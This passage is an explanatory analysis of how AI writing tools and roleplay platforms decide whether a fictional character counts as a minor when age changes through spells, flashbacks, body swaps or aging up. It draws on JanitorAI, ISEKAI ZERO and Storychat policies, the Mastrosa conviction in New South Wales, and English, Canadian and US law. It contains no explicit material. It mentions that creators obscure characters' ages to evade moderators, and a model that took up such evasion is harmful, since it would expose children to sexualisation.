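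To test the four devices, a long conversation also needs a character whose age changes partway through. If the character is 15 throughout, the test shows whether the model keeps refusing under pressure, but not whether it notices when an adult character becomes a child. Ideally, the age also changes back, so that the test detects a model that keeps refusing after the character is an adult again.

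Such a test needs no sexual content. The tester can give the model Ines's story, stop after each scene and ask for her bodily age, her mental age and which rule would apply. The correct ages are 34 in the shop, nine in body but adult in mind under the spell, 15 in the flashback, and 34 after the clock strikes. The tester could then replace the early chapters with a summary and ask again, to check whether the model still gets her age right without the sentence that first stated it.

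A model might answer all these questions correctly and still make mistakes while writing, when nobody is asking about ages. To test for this, the tester would have to request a scene the model should refuse. A developer can avoid producing the forbidden text by having the model output only "write" or "refuse".

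## JanitorAI's guidelines: a roleplay platform that names age regression and aging up

JanitorAI is a website where people roleplay with characters that other users have written. A creator writes a character's personality, a scenario and an opening message, and a language model plays the character. The person chatting also plays a character, called a persona. JanitorAI admits only adults and allows explicit sexual content. According to Forbes Croatia's *Kako su trojica mladića izgradila najveću AI platformu za romantične fantazije*, the company claims 2.5 million daily users. Much of what they write is fantasy romance, a genre that often features spells and immortal characters.

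JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content* policy, last revised on 15 June 2026, covers several cases that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans leave open: aging up, age regression, and a stated age that doesn't match the rest of the description. It is also much stricter than those bans, because it allows no main character or persona under 18, even in a story without romance or sex. That may suit a site where almost any chat can become sexual, but a writing tool for novelists would lose most stories about childhood if its developer copied the policy.

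### A stated age of 18 is not enough

JanitorAI requires a character's images, behaviour, relationships and setting to fit the stated age, so writing "18" isn't enough to make a character an adult. Any contradiction counts against the character. Examples include a guardian, compulsory schooling, the word "teenager", and phrases that set "the adults" apart from the character. Heavy emphasis on innocence or childlike behaviour also counts, especially alongside repeated words such as "tiny". The age must also be specific, so a creator can't write "same as user", even though every user is supposed to be an adult.

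Under the policy's general test, moderators ignore the stated age and read everything else. If the rest gives the "overall impression of being a minor", they treat the character as one. They therefore treat a character described as a child as a minor even if the profile states an adult age. A stated age of 15 also makes a character a minor, whatever else the profile contains.

| Stated age | Rest of the profile | Decision |
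|---|---|---|
| 34 | Owns a clock shop and employs an apprentice | Adult |
| 18 | Lives with a guardian and attends compulsory school | Minor |
| "Same as user" | Works as a nurse | Minor, until the creator states an adult age |
| 300 | Stopped growing at 12 | Minor |

This is a better test than AI Dungeon's 2021 filter, which could react to the phrase "year-old" alone, because someone who reads a whole profile can tell that a short woman is an adult if the profile also mentions her mortgage.

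The test still misclassifies some adult characters. People of 18 and 19 are teenagers, and some are still at school, so an accurate portrait of an 18-year-old in her final year could fail. Read literally, the item about guardians would also exclude a 40-year-old with a brain injury whose brother is her legal guardian. Two moderators may form different impressions of the same profile. On a site that allows explicit content, wrongly removing an adult character probably does less harm than leaving up a child character. A writing assistant has less reason to accept such errors, because it can ask the writer about the character.

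### Aging up fictional characters

JanitorAI allows creators to age up a character who is a minor in the original work, but changing the stated age isn't enough here either. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines* for characters from existing media, dated October 2025, require the profile to establish that the timeline has moved past the character's minor years. The character must be adult in body and mind. The June 2026 policy adds that the character's history, roles and surroundings must belong to adult life. Creators also can't use pictures of the character as a minor, including pictures of an actor in the role.

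Suppose again that Ines is 12 in a published children's book. A profile would pass if it said twenty-two years had passed and gave her a shop, an apprentice and a history as an adult. If the creator only changed her age from 12 to 18 and kept the same schoolteacher and bedtime, JanitorAI would still treat her as the 12-year-old in the book.

The timeline requirement also applies to characters who never age. A creator who wants an adult version of a cartoon schoolboy has to write a time skip. JanitorAI rejects characters who have been "ageless" since childhood.

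JanitorAI bans any attempt to age up a living person who is under 18, and the June revision was made to clarify this point. A writer can decide that twenty-two years have passed for a fictional character like Ines, but a real child is still a child however the story describes them. The clause concerns people who are minors now, so a story about a 40-year-old actor as a schoolboy would instead come under the general ban on minor characters.

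### Where the age has to be written

JanitorAI also requires creators to use the profile's personality or scenario field to state that a character is an adult. If the age appears only in the title, tags, public blurb or opening message, moderators remove the character, because the system doesn't reliably retain text in those places.

According to JanitorAI's user guide *Tokens*, the site's own model could usually hold 8,000 to 9,000 tokens in August 2025, including the personality and scenario. As in AI Dungeon, the oldest messages drop out first, and users get no warning. A 3,000-token profile would leave 5,000 to 6,000 tokens for the chat, or around 4,000 words. SillyTavern, another roleplay program, likewise sends a character's description with every request but sends the opening message only at the start.

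The rule about permanent fields therefore prevents one common failure, because the model still receives the line "Ines is 34" after 200 messages, without a trigger word like those in AI Dungeon.

But a fixed note doesn't change with the story, so that line is wrong while a spell makes Ines nine. The messages that describe the spell may also drop out of the model's context before the spell ends.

JanitorAI has another permanent field, called "chat memory", that could hold the missing information. Users can add notes to it during a chat, and the guide recommends it for reminding the model of important events. A note that the spell is still active and that Ines has a nine-year-old's body would stay available until somebody deleted it. JanitorAI bans such characters, but a tool that allows children in non-sexual stories could use the same design, with a character's date of birth in the profile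 and the scene age in a note that changes with the story.

### Age play and age regression

JanitorAI allows age play, in which adults act as if they were another age, only if every character is unmistakably an adult and keeps adult judgement throughout. It bans age regression, in which a character's mind returns to a childlike state, whatever the age of the character's body. The ban covers childlike identities in stories about dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has more than one identity.

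Pretend and magical age regression can both involve an adult who talks like a child, so a model has to look for signs of what the character understands. A 34-year-old who is pretending knows she is 34 and can stop, but she can't stop if a spell has left her with a nine-year-old's understanding.

Those signs can disappear in a long chat. If only the first few messages establish the pretence, the text available to the model may later show only a character who behaves like a child. Since JanitorAI requires an adult mind throughout, the safe decision is to treat the scene as age regression unless the recent text still shows one.

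Even if a platform allows such a story, it can still be illegal in some places. A court has convicted a novelist over a book in which an adult character acts as a child.

JanitorAI's wording on mental capacity is broader than it needs to be. A character who lacks full adult cognition, autonomy and decision-making counts as a minor, which read literally includes an 80-year-old man with dementia. Inability to consent is a good reason to keep a character out of sexual scenes, whatever the character's age. But treating the man with dementia as a minor would also ban him as a main character in a story about his family with no sexual content.

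### De-aging that leaves the mind adult

The clock's spell is a different test of these rules because it gives Ines a nine-year-old's body but leaves her mind adult. JanitorAI calls mental capacity the "determining factor" in its section on age play and age regression. A creator who read only that section could argue that Ines still counts as 34.

The requirements on appearance rule this out. Ignoring her stated age, Ines under the spell gives the overall impression of a child, because her sleeves hang past her hands and she can't reach her workbench. The clause on mental capacity adds a condition for characters who already look like adults, so it doesn't excuse a character who looks like a child. The rules for aged-up characters explicitly require an adult "in both mind and body".

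Taken together, the clauses lead to these decisions about sexual content:

| Change | Bodily age | Mental age | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spell makes only Ines's body younger | 9 | 34 | Refuse | Appearance |
| A spell makes only Ines's mind younger | 34 | 9 | Refuse | Age regression |
| A treatment makes a man of 80 physically young | 25 | 80 | Treat as an adult | Adult in body and mind |
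| A 13-year-old girl is in her mother's body | 40 | 13 | Refuse | Mental capacity |
| Her 40-year-old mother is in the girl's body | 13 | 40 | Refuse | Appearance |

JanitorAI's guidelines don't mention body swaps, but their conditions lead to the same result as the cautious interpretation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans. Because the guidelines require both an adult body and an adult mind, moderators don't have to decide which matters more.

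### What happens to flashbacks

JanitorAI allows children only as background characters. A profile can mention that someone has a ten-year-old daughter who loves cats, but it can't develop the daughter in detail, give her featured dialogue in the opening message or make her important to the action. These limits apply even to a family story with no sexual content.

The policy doesn't mention flashbacks, but Ines's would break the rules because its main character is Ines at 15, even though she only ruins a watch. Creators can probably refer to a character's childhood, as in a sentence where the adult Ines remembers the watch, but they can't set a scene there. A survivor's story could mention that something happened when she was eight, but it couldn't show her at school the next morning.

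The restriction makes the model's task easier because, if every main character is an adult in every scene, the model doesn't have to detect when a flashback starts or ends. But JanitorAI achieves this by excluding stories in which ages change, so its policy offers little help to a developer who wants to allow them.

### Two platforms with different limits

ISEKAI ZERO, another platform for user-made interactive stories, allows children as full characters. Its *Content Creator Guide* requires creators to apply a "SFW Only" ("safe for work") tag if any character is under 18, looks under 18 or has a child's mind, and the tag blocks sexual content throughout the story. Ines's flashback could then appear in full, but her love affair at 34 would have to stay non-sexual, even many chapters later. The model doesn't have to track her age from scene to scene, because the tag never changes.

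The guide has stricter rules for some time skips. Two classmates of 16 can meet again at 26 and fall in love, though the tag still rules out sex if the story has shown them at 16. A teacher of 30 and a pupil of 16 can't become a couple, even if the romance starts ten years later, when they are 40 and 26. ISEKAI ZERO bans romance between a character and an authority figure who knew them as a minor, and plots in which an adult waits for a minor to turn 18. Its rule considers how the relationship began as well as the characters' ages in the scene, so it forbids later romances that a rule based only on scene age would allow.

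ISEKAI ZERO applies similar reasoning to schools. If the final-year pupils are 18, the younger pupils must be minors, so the setting can't appear in adult content even if the school is called an academy.

Storychat, a platform for AI stories and character chats, does not ban non-sexual child characters in its guidelines. Under Storychat's *User Guide* (2026), users must be at least 13, or 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area. Adults can turn off a filter to read non-explicit sexual content. The guide is stricter than JanitorAI about aging up, but it words the rule in two ways. One passage prohibits sexual content about aged-up characters "who are depicted, described, or coded as minors". Another bans sexualising minors, including "'aged-up' depictions of minor characters".

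Ines is 12 in the book and convincingly written as a 34-year-old in the fan's version, so she would pass under the first wording and fail under the second. Supporters of the second wording could argue that readers still recognise the child, and that moderators needn't judge whether she has grown up convincingly. JanitorAI's approach gives more weight to the fact that children become adults and that writers can imagine them as adults. The stricter wording is easier to apply, but would exclude a love story set twenty years after a children's book ends.

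| | Flashback to Ines at 15, non-sexual | Sexual content about Ines at 34 in the same story | Ines aged up from 12 to 34 for an adult story |
|---|---|---|---|
| JanitorAI | Brief mention only | Possible if the flashback is only a mention | Possible if she is adult in body, mind and life stage |
| ISEKAI ZERO | Possible with the tag | Refuse, because the tag covers the whole story | Refuse if the book is under copyright |
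| Storychat | Possible | Non-explicit only, for adults with the filter off | Depends on which wording applies |

ISEKAI ZERO never allows copyrighted characters of any age in adult stories, so its answer in the last column is unrelated to child safety.

### Evidence of enforcement

There is little evidence about how well these rules work. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, covers characters active on five platforms, including JanitorAI, at the end of January 2025. Graphika found over 100 characters or scenarios that sexualised minors on four of the platforms, and thousands on the fifth, Chub AI. The report gives no separate figure for JanitorAI. The researchers used search terms, so they would have missed characters whose profiles avoided those terms, and they couldn't count what moderators had already removed.

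JanitorAI banned content related to minors long before Graphika's search. Users described a ban in September 2023, according to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*. A ban alone had evidently not kept such characters off the platforms. Graphika also found that creators obscured characters' ages to avoid moderators, which is a good reason to look beyond the stated age. But its search predates the current policy, so it can't show whether the overall-impression test has helped.

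The test also takes more work than a keyword search, because someone has to read the whole profile. Forbes Croatia reported in May 2026 that JanitorAI had three full-time employees and a few outside contractors. Users and moderators had criticized the company for relying on automated tools and volunteers for moderation, according to Kurir's *Šok iz Silicijumske doline*. The company later changed the system and promised a more professional approach.

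JanitorAI has also tightened its rules since October 2025, when its *Content Guidelines* on minor characters gave creators 24 hours to replace an image that looked too young or to add a missing age. The June 2026 policy omits this grace period and adds the distinction between age play and age regression.

Honest creators may find it hard to learn from a mistake. According to JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, moderators can remove a character under the label "Minor Content" when the only problem is an inconsistent age, and they don't explain decisions in detail. Someone who ages up Ines and forgets to delete one reference to her school could lose the character without finding out why. JanitorAI said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that it wasn't satisfied with its process and was planning an on-site appeals system and direct messages between moderators and creators.

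Checks on users' own ages can be weak too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that many romantic chatbot platforms claim to have robust safety policies but often ask users only to tick a box.

Reviewing profiles can't catch an age that changes during a chat. ISEKAI ZERO holds creators responsible for the profiles and opening messages they write, but not for dialogue that the AI generates during play. Storychat acknowledges that its safety systems can't guarantee that prohibited content will never appear. A moderator could correctly approve Ines at 34, and then, twenty messages into a private chat, a spell could turn her into a nine-year-old. At that point, only the model or an automatic filter could stop a sexual scene before the user reads it.

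## The Mastrosa case: a novel whose character was stated to be 18

A court in New South Wales, Australia, has convicted the novelist Lauren Mastrosa over her erotic novel *Daddy's Little Toy*. The book is about a woman, Lucy, who role-plays as a toddler with her father's best friend, Arthur. It repeatedly gives Lucy's age as 18, but in February 2026 a magistrate ruled that it was still child abuse material because the sexual scenes described her as a young child. JanitorAI's moderators can similarly remove a character whose profile gives an age of 18 but describes a child.

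News reports of the case don't mention AI. But the magistrate had to decide whether a character's stated age outweighs everything else a scene conveys about how old the character is, and the same question arises for language models.

### From advance release to appeal

Mastrosa worked in marketing for a Christian charity, BaptistCare, and wrote under the name Tori Woods. In March 2025 she released the book to 21 advance readers, but it was never published more widely. Extracts soon spread online and caused an outcry, according to *What is the meaning of "child abuse material"?* (2025), an article by the law firm Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia. After a complaint, police arrested her at home on 21 March and charged her with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material. They also found 16 printed copies, according to Bolza's court report for the news agency AAP, *Christian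 erotic author wrote child abuse fiction*.

On 10 February 2026 Bree Chisholm, the magistrate at Blacktown Local Court, found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges. On 28 April she imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which an offender serves outside prison under conditions. Mastrosa also went on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. Bolza reports in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book* that Chisholm ruled out a sentence without a conviction because of how much Mastrosa had written about sexual activity with "such a young child".

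Mastrosa immediately appealed against the conviction and the sentence. Parramatta District Court was due to hear the appeal in June 2026, according to Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*. News outlets don't seem to have reported the outcome, so it is unclear whether the conviction still stands.

### How New South Wales law covers a novel

Section 91FB of New South Wales' *Crimes Act 1900* defines child abuse material as material that "depicts or describes" a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child" in a way that reasonable people would find offensive in all the circumstances. The definition covers material that presents the person as a victim of torture, cruelty or physical abuse, in a sexual pose or sexual activity, or in the presence of someone else in such a pose or activity. It also covers material that presents the person's private parts.

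"Describes" covers written text. "Implied to be" covers a character whom the text presents as a child without saying so, or while saying the opposite. The state's parliament added "implied to be" in 2010. Until then, according to the explanatory note to NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Bill 2010*, the definition covered only a person who was or appeared to be a child. "Appears" suits a photograph, where a viewer can see a face. "Implied" fits fiction better because a novel's readers have only the text to suggest what a character looks like.

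Australian courts have rejected the argument that invented characters fall outside the definition because it requires "a person". Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia's article cites *McEwen v Simmons*, in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a conviction over sexual images of characters from *The Simpsons* and held that cartoon characters could count as persons. In a Tasmanian case, *Traynor v McCullough* (2011), the court upheld a conviction for possessing a book of fictional stories.

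An earlier New South Wales case, *R v Jarrold* (2010), was about messages in a chat room. The Court of Criminal Appeal said it "was irrelevant" whether the messages described fantasies or real events, as quoted in Mondaq's *Child pornography and child abuse material offences across Australia*. The appeal was about the sentence, so the remark may carry less weight than a ruling on the definition itself.

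According to Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia, "child" means someone under 16 in this state law but under 18 in Australia's federal law. A character the text implies is 17 would therefore fall outside the state definition but could still fall within the federal one. This difference didn't affect Mastrosa's case, because Lucy role-plays as a toddler. Anthropic's limit is 18 whichever law applies.

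The court must also decide whether the material is offensive. Under the Act, it must consider the standards of reasonable adults, any literary, artistic, educational or journalistic merit, and the material's general character, including whether it is medical, legal or scientific. This requirement is important because the definition includes cruelty as well as sex. A serious novel in which a father beats his son describes a child as a victim of physical abuse, and it is lawful only because reasonable people wouldn't find the description offensive in context.

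Under New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Child Pornography and Abuse Material) Act 2010*, a writer can commit the offence without publishing anything. Producing such material includes making it by any means, disseminating it includes sending it to one other person, and possession alone is an offence.

### The defence and the magistrate's answer

Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that Lucy was an adult throughout. "She's pretending to be three, it's a fantasy," she told the court, according to Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*. Cunneen said the law didn't stop people from writing about adults who play such roles. She gave the example of a man dressed as a baby on a float at Mardi Gras, Sydney's gay and lesbian parade, three times. She also argued that the book didn't depict a real child.

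The second argument is hard to reconcile with the statute, which includes people the text only implies are children, or with the earlier cases on cartoons and invented stories. The first is stronger, since an adult who pretends to be a child is still an adult, but the parade is an imperfect comparison. Spectators can see a grown man under the costume, whereas a reader knows only what the text says about Lucy. If a scene describes only childlike features, the reader may no longer picture an adult.

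The prosecutor argued that references to Lucy's age elsewhere in the book did not change what particular chapters described. He said that someone who tore out those chapters and read them alone would be reading child abuse material.

Chisholm read the whole novel and agreed that the chapters implied a child. She acknowledged the repeated references to Lucy being 18, according to The Independent's *Australian court rules that 'undeniably offensive' erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse*. She weighed them against Lucy's childlike speech, clothing and behaviour. She considered it important that these descriptions appeared in the sexual scenes, and said they left the reader with a mental image of a young child.

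Her reasoning therefore depended on where the childlike details appeared as well as how many there were. Neither Lucy's job in a toy shop nor a tantrum in an otherwise ordinary chapter would make her a child. In the terms used for Ines, Chisholm looked at how the text presented Lucy in the scene being read and treated her stated age as one piece of evidence about that presentation. Readers were also warned to expect a fantasy, through content warnings that included one for infantilisation, but this didn't change the outcome either.

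An AI system can use the prosecutor's idea of reading chapters alone to identify an unacceptable scene, but not to establish that a scene is acceptable. If a sexual scene read alone presents its character as a child, an adult age stated on an earlier page doesn't make it acceptable. A scene with no sign of childhood may still be about a child if a flashback began on an earlier page.

### Two links to childhood

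Liam Matson, the police officer who had read the entire book, testified for the prosecution and disagreed that Lucy was always 18. He pointed to an early section from Arthur's point of view that refers back to Lucy as a three-year-old, and said that the book's sexual content began there. Under questioning, he conceded that sexual intercourse and touching occurred only in sections where she was 18.

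The book therefore had two separate links to childhood. Scenes set in the present described an adult as though she were a child. In Arthur's account of the past, at least as the officer read it, an adult's sexual interest in her dated from when she really was a child. Fixing either one would leave the other in place. For example, a writer could describe Lucy as a mature woman in every scene and still keep Arthur's account of the past.

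The reported parts of Chisholm's ruling rely on how Lucy is described in the story's present. Chisholm referred to Lucy's language and behaviour during sexual activity, and the officer had conceded that all such activity took place when Lucy was 18. None of the news reports quotes a finding about Arthur's earlier interest, but they quote only extracts from her reasons, so she may have considered it.

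The state definition may not cover the second feature alone. Its sexual criteria require a pose, an activity or private parts, and a sentence that only reports an adult's desire for a child may contain none of these. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors is easier to apply, because presenting a three-year-old as an object of desire sexualises the child even if no sexual act takes place and the narrator is looking back fifteen years later.

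The scene age still applies here, but one scene can refer to the same person at two ages, and a model has to account for that. In the examples below, Ines is 34 in the story's present, and a writer has asked for a love scene.

| What the text adds | Decision | Relation to the Mastrosa ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ines speaks and behaves as an adult | Treat as an adult | None |
| Ines pretends to be nine, and the scene describes her as a child | Refuse | The closest match |
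| Her partner's sexual interest in her dates from when she was 15 | Refuse unless the writer removes that history | Not in the reported reasons |
| An old friend remembers the watch she ruined at 15 | Treat as an adult | None |

The third row resembles ISEKAI ZERO's ban on romances with an authority figure who knew the character as a minor, but is narrower. Two people who knew each other when one was 15 can fall in love at 34 and 50 without the story sexualising the earlier years. The problem arises when, in the story, the adult's desire began while the other person was a child.

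In the fourth row, the friend's memory only mentions Ines at 15, so it doesn't change her scene age.

### The free-expression objection

Critics of such laws argue that a state shouldn't punish a writer for an invented story, however unpleasant. *Sydney author guilty over child abuse sex novel*, from the Kazakh news agency Qazinform, compares the case with Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, which portrays a man's relationship with a minor and is widely regarded as a major novel. It may seem strange that a court can convict Mastrosa over a character who is 18 while bookshops sell *Lolita*.

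Lolita is clearly a minor, so a court considering Nabokov's novel would focus on whether reasonable people find it offensive in all the circumstances, including its literary merit. In Mastrosa's case, the court also had to decide whether the character was a child. Chisholm called the book "undeniably offensive", but the news reports don't describe how she assessed its merit.

In 2010, the New South Wales Parliament removed the defence of genuine artistic purpose and made artistic merit one of the factors in deciding whether material is offensive. Writers lost some protection, because the old defence depended on what the author was trying to do and could cover a sincere but clumsy book. The merit factor favours authors whom critics already admire, and someone self-publishing an erotic novel has no published criticism to show a magistrate.

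The test is also hard to apply in advance. Cunneen argued that police officers could form their own views of what counted as child abuse material. The officer who read the book agreed that police had no formal training in classifying such material under federal law. Mastrosa told police that she didn't want the book in circulation if it was unintentionally incriminating. At sentencing, Cunneen said her client had set out to write an erotic book and had made a mistake. Writers who fear making the same mistake may also avoid lawful subjects.

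The prosecution answered that the novel normalised child abuse material and fuelled the market for child exploitation. Chisholm stressed deterrence and said she could not minimise the sexual exploitation of children, even when the defendant was an unlikely one. The normalisation argument applies whether the character's stated age is 18 or 8, because readers take in the description as well as the number. The claim about the market needs evidence, and the news reports mention none beyond the book itself.

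The objection seems strongest against the criminal penalty. Someone can doubt that Mastrosa belonged on a register for eight years and still think a company should stop its model from writing the same scenes. If a model refuses, the writer loses one scene, which she can revise so that the character is clearly an adult. But a model's rule affects far more writers than a magistrate ever sees, so a careless rule could suppress more lawful fiction than the prosecution did.

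### Age play on platforms and in court

Cunneen described Lucy as an adult who knew she was pretending, which is close to the age play that JanitorAI allows. A platform can therefore permit a kind of fiction that has led to a conviction in Sydney.

The conflict may be narrower in practice, because JanitorAI's overall-impression test resembles how Chisholm assessed the novel, and its moderators might well have removed Lucy. The main difference is what counts as proof of adulthood. JanitorAI's rule on age play gives great weight to the character's mind, while Chisholm looked at the impression the description leaves on the reader. A character's private knowledge that she is pretending may not change that impression.

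A court would examine the finished text as well as the profile that moderators approved. A long chat could come to resemble the chapters that the prosecutor wanted to read in isolation.

A user in New South Wales can't rely on a platform's permission as a defence. Under the 2010 Act, possession includes having control of data, so keeping a saved chat could count. The Act gives a defence to someone who received such material unsolicited and took reasonable steps to get rid of it once they knew what it was. That could help a user whose model introduced the content unprompted. The defence doesn't cover producing or disseminating the material, and it is unlikely to help someone who asked for the scene.

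Another defence covers material classified under Australia's national classification scheme, unless it was refused classification. This can help the publisher of an established book or film. A story that a model has just written has no classification, so the user can't rely on this defence.

### What the ruling means for AI-written text

The Local Court is the lowest criminal court in New South Wales, and its rulings don't bind other courts in the state or elsewhere. Chisholm's decision shows how one magistrate applied the statute to one book, and the District Court may since have taken a different view.

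The ruling also doesn't decide who is responsible when a model writes the text. Mastrosa spent months writing her novel, so it was clear that she had produced it. With a chatbot, the user supplies a request, the model supplies the words and a company runs the service. The Act's broad definition of producing could plausibly include a person who asks for such a passage, but the case didn't test that. A user who couldn't reasonably have known what the model would write might have a defence, because the Act excuses people who neither knew nor could be expected to know that they had produced child abuse material.

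Developers can't rely on a line such as "all characters are over 18" alone. The novel stated Lucy's age many times, and that didn't help. When a scene drifts towards describing an adult as childlike, a model should stop the sexual content or rewrite the character as an adult in her speech, behaviour and surroundings. Another reminder of her age wouldn't fix the problem.

The court didn't have to consider magical age changes, because Lucy has an adult body and an adult mind within the story. If the text can still imply that she is a child, it would be hard to argue that Ines isn't one while under the spell, since her body is nine. The answer is less certain when a 13-year-old's mind is in her mother's body. A scene might describe only an adult woman, leaving readers to know from the plot that she is 13, and Chisholm's reported reasoning doesn't cover whether the plot alone would be enough.

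## How English, Canadian and US law treat characters of uncertain age

The New South Wales conviction rested on a definition that covers anyone a text implies is a child. English, Canadian and US laws are worded differently, and several apply only to pictures. A court in England or the United States may never have to decide how old a character in a written story is.

### England and Wales: the predominant impression

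Section 62 of the UK's *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image of a child", including an imaginary child. The image must be pornographic, obscene and sexual in one of the ways the Act lists. Section 62 covers drawings, cartoons and computer-made pictures, while the *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers photographs and images that look like photographs.

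An invented figure has no actual age to prove, so under section 65 the court considers how the figure looks. It must treat the image as one of a child if the image gives that impression. If some of the physical characteristics aren't a child's, the court goes by the "predominant impression".

By this test, a picture of Ines under the spell clearly shows a child. Her date of birth and her knowledge of clocks aren't physical characteristics, and if the spell left a streak of grey in her hair, that would be one adult feature on a figure that otherwise looks nine.

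Body swaps are harder to classify. A picture of a 40-year-old mother in her 13-year-old daughter's body shows a child, while a picture of the daughter in her mother's body gives the impression of an adult. The Act also defines a child as a person under 18, so a prosecutor could argue that the daughter is 13 whatever body she is in, especially if the captions keep mentioning her age. But that argument looks weak, because section 65 resolves conflicts by the impression an image conveys.

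Under section 62, the story around an image can also affect whether the image is pornographic, but not whether the character is a child. An image that would be pornographic alone may not be if it is an integral part of a story told in pictures and the story as a whole wasn't made mainly for sexual arousal. The explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* give a mainstream or documentary film as an example.

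None of these provisions covers prose. Written stories fall under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which criminalises publishing an obscene work or having one for publication for gain, but not merely possessing one. A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to read it. The Act provides a defence for publication that serves the public good, including in the interests of literature. A jury might well find a story obscene because it sexualises a child, but the Act has no test for deciding whether a character is a child.

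### Canada: what a reasonable observer would see

Section 163.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) covers both pictures and written work. It applies to a picture that shows explicit sexual activity by someone who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. It applies to written work that encourages illegal sexual activity with a person under 18, or whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose.

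The words "depicted as" mean that the law can cover a picture even when the person in it is an adult. Under the Code, someone who makes a picture believing that the person in it is an adult has a defence only if they took all reasonable steps to check the person's age and to ensure that the picture doesn't depict an adult as a minor.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), an appeal by prosecutors after lower courts had ruled against the ban on possession. The Court held that "person" includes people in visual works of the imagination. A figure is depicted as under 18 if a reasonable observer would perceive it that way, so the artist's private view of the figure's age doesn't settle the question.

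A reasonable observer would probably see a drawing of Ines under the spell as a drawing of a nine-year-old. The defence has a slightly stronger argument than in England, because the observer might read the captions and conclude that the comic depicts an enchanted woman of 34. Captions could weaken the defence in the case of the swapped daughter, because an observer who has read the whole comic might perceive a 13-year-old even though the drawing shows a woman of 40.

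Canada's definitions for written material refer to a person under 18, without the words "depicted as", and the activity must be one that would be an offence under the Criminal Code. A story about an adult who pretends to be a child is therefore harder to fit within Canada's wording than within the New South Wales definition. For a de-aged character, a court would have to decide whether sexual activity with a 34-year-old in a nine-year-old's body "would be an offence", and the Code wasn't written with such cases in mind. A judge who considered the law's purpose of preventing harm to children would have good reason to find that it would be.

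*Sharpe* also gave artists broad protection. At the time, text was illegal only if it advocated or counselled sexual offences against children, which the Court took to mean actively encouraging such offences. A defence of artistic merit covered anything that could reasonably be viewed as art, and once the accused pointed to some support for the defence, prosecutors had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court upheld most of the possession ban but added exceptions, including one for written or visual work that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use.

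Parliament narrowed that protection in 2005. It added the second written definition, which applies even if the material does not encourage abuse. It also replaced the artistic merit defence with a two-part defence, as the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *R v Katigbak* (2011). The act must have a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18.

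### The Godbout acquittal and what has changed since

The 2005 changes led to the prosecution of Yvan Godbout, a Quebec horror novelist. His *Hansel et Gretel* (2017) retells the fairy tale with a brother and sister who suffer physical, psychological and sexual abuse. It carried a content warning and was on sale in Costco. A member of the public complained, and police arrested Godbout in 2018. Prosecutors charged him and his publisher, Éditions ADA; the charge against Godbout was producing child pornography. The writers' organisation PEN International, in *Canada* (2020), called the prosecution a significant test of free expression.

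In *Godbout c. Procureure générale du Québec* (2020), both characters were plainly children, so the dispute was about whether a novelist could describe their abuse without endorsing it. Justice Marc-André Blanchard of Quebec's Superior Court counted fourteen passages that might meet the definition of written child pornography. He acquitted Godbout because he struck down that definition, along with the part of the defence about undue risk, as unjustified limits on Godbout's constitutional rights. The publisher was also acquitted, according to Carolino's *Quebec court acquits fiction author of child pornography charges* (2020).

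Much of Blanchard's reasoning concerned books by other writers. Defence lawyers had supplied a list of French-language editions and works containing sexual descriptions of under-18s, including Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* and Stephen King's *It*. Blanchard noted that some of the writers had won the Nobel Prize and other major awards. The list also included survivors' memoirs, which Quebec's government conceded were central to free expression. A survivor's blunt account of their own abuse could still meet the definition, and the survivor would then have to rely on the statutory defence to avoid a conviction.

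Blanchard also considered how much of a book a court should read. Earlier in 2020, Ontario's Court of Appeal had ruled in *R v McSween*, a case involving more than 4,000 pages of text messages, 36 of which were sexual. It held that the trial judge should have assessed the sexual messages on their own, because otherwise anyone could hide illegal material among innocent pages. Blanchard thought that a novelist could never win under this approach, since a passage describing abuse, read alone, has no other dominant characteristic. He preferred a 1962 Supreme Court decision on *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which required judges to read the objectionable passages in the context of the whole book.

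The Ontario approach works better for a long roleplay chat in which a few sexual messages about a child are scattered among hundreds of harmless ones. Blanchard's approach suits a novel, because a reader can't tell from one passage whether the book is meant to condemn what it describes.

Quebec's attorney general tried to take the case directly to the Supreme Court of Canada. The court dismissed the application in April 2021 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Quebec v. Yvan Godbout* (2021), so it never decided whether Blanchard was right. His ruling came from a Quebec trial court, and judges in other provinces don't have to follow it.

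Parliament hasn't rewritten the parts he struck down. In October 2025 it replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" (Government of Canada, *Criminal Code*, 2025), and another amendment in 2026 changed the wording about images. The version current to 12 November 2026 still contains the definition of written material and the undue-risk condition, so a novelist reading it wouldn't learn that a court had declared both invalid.

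### United States: three laws that ask different questions

US federal child pornography law mainly protects real children. It doesn't cover written stories, and the age that matters is normally the real age of the person in the picture, so an adult actor playing a 15-year-old isn't a minor. Congress extended the law to images that only appeared to show minors, but the Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

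Under the US Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole and judged by community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The word "describes" means the test can apply to text. As in England, the character's age may influence the verdict, but the test doesn't require a jury to determine it.

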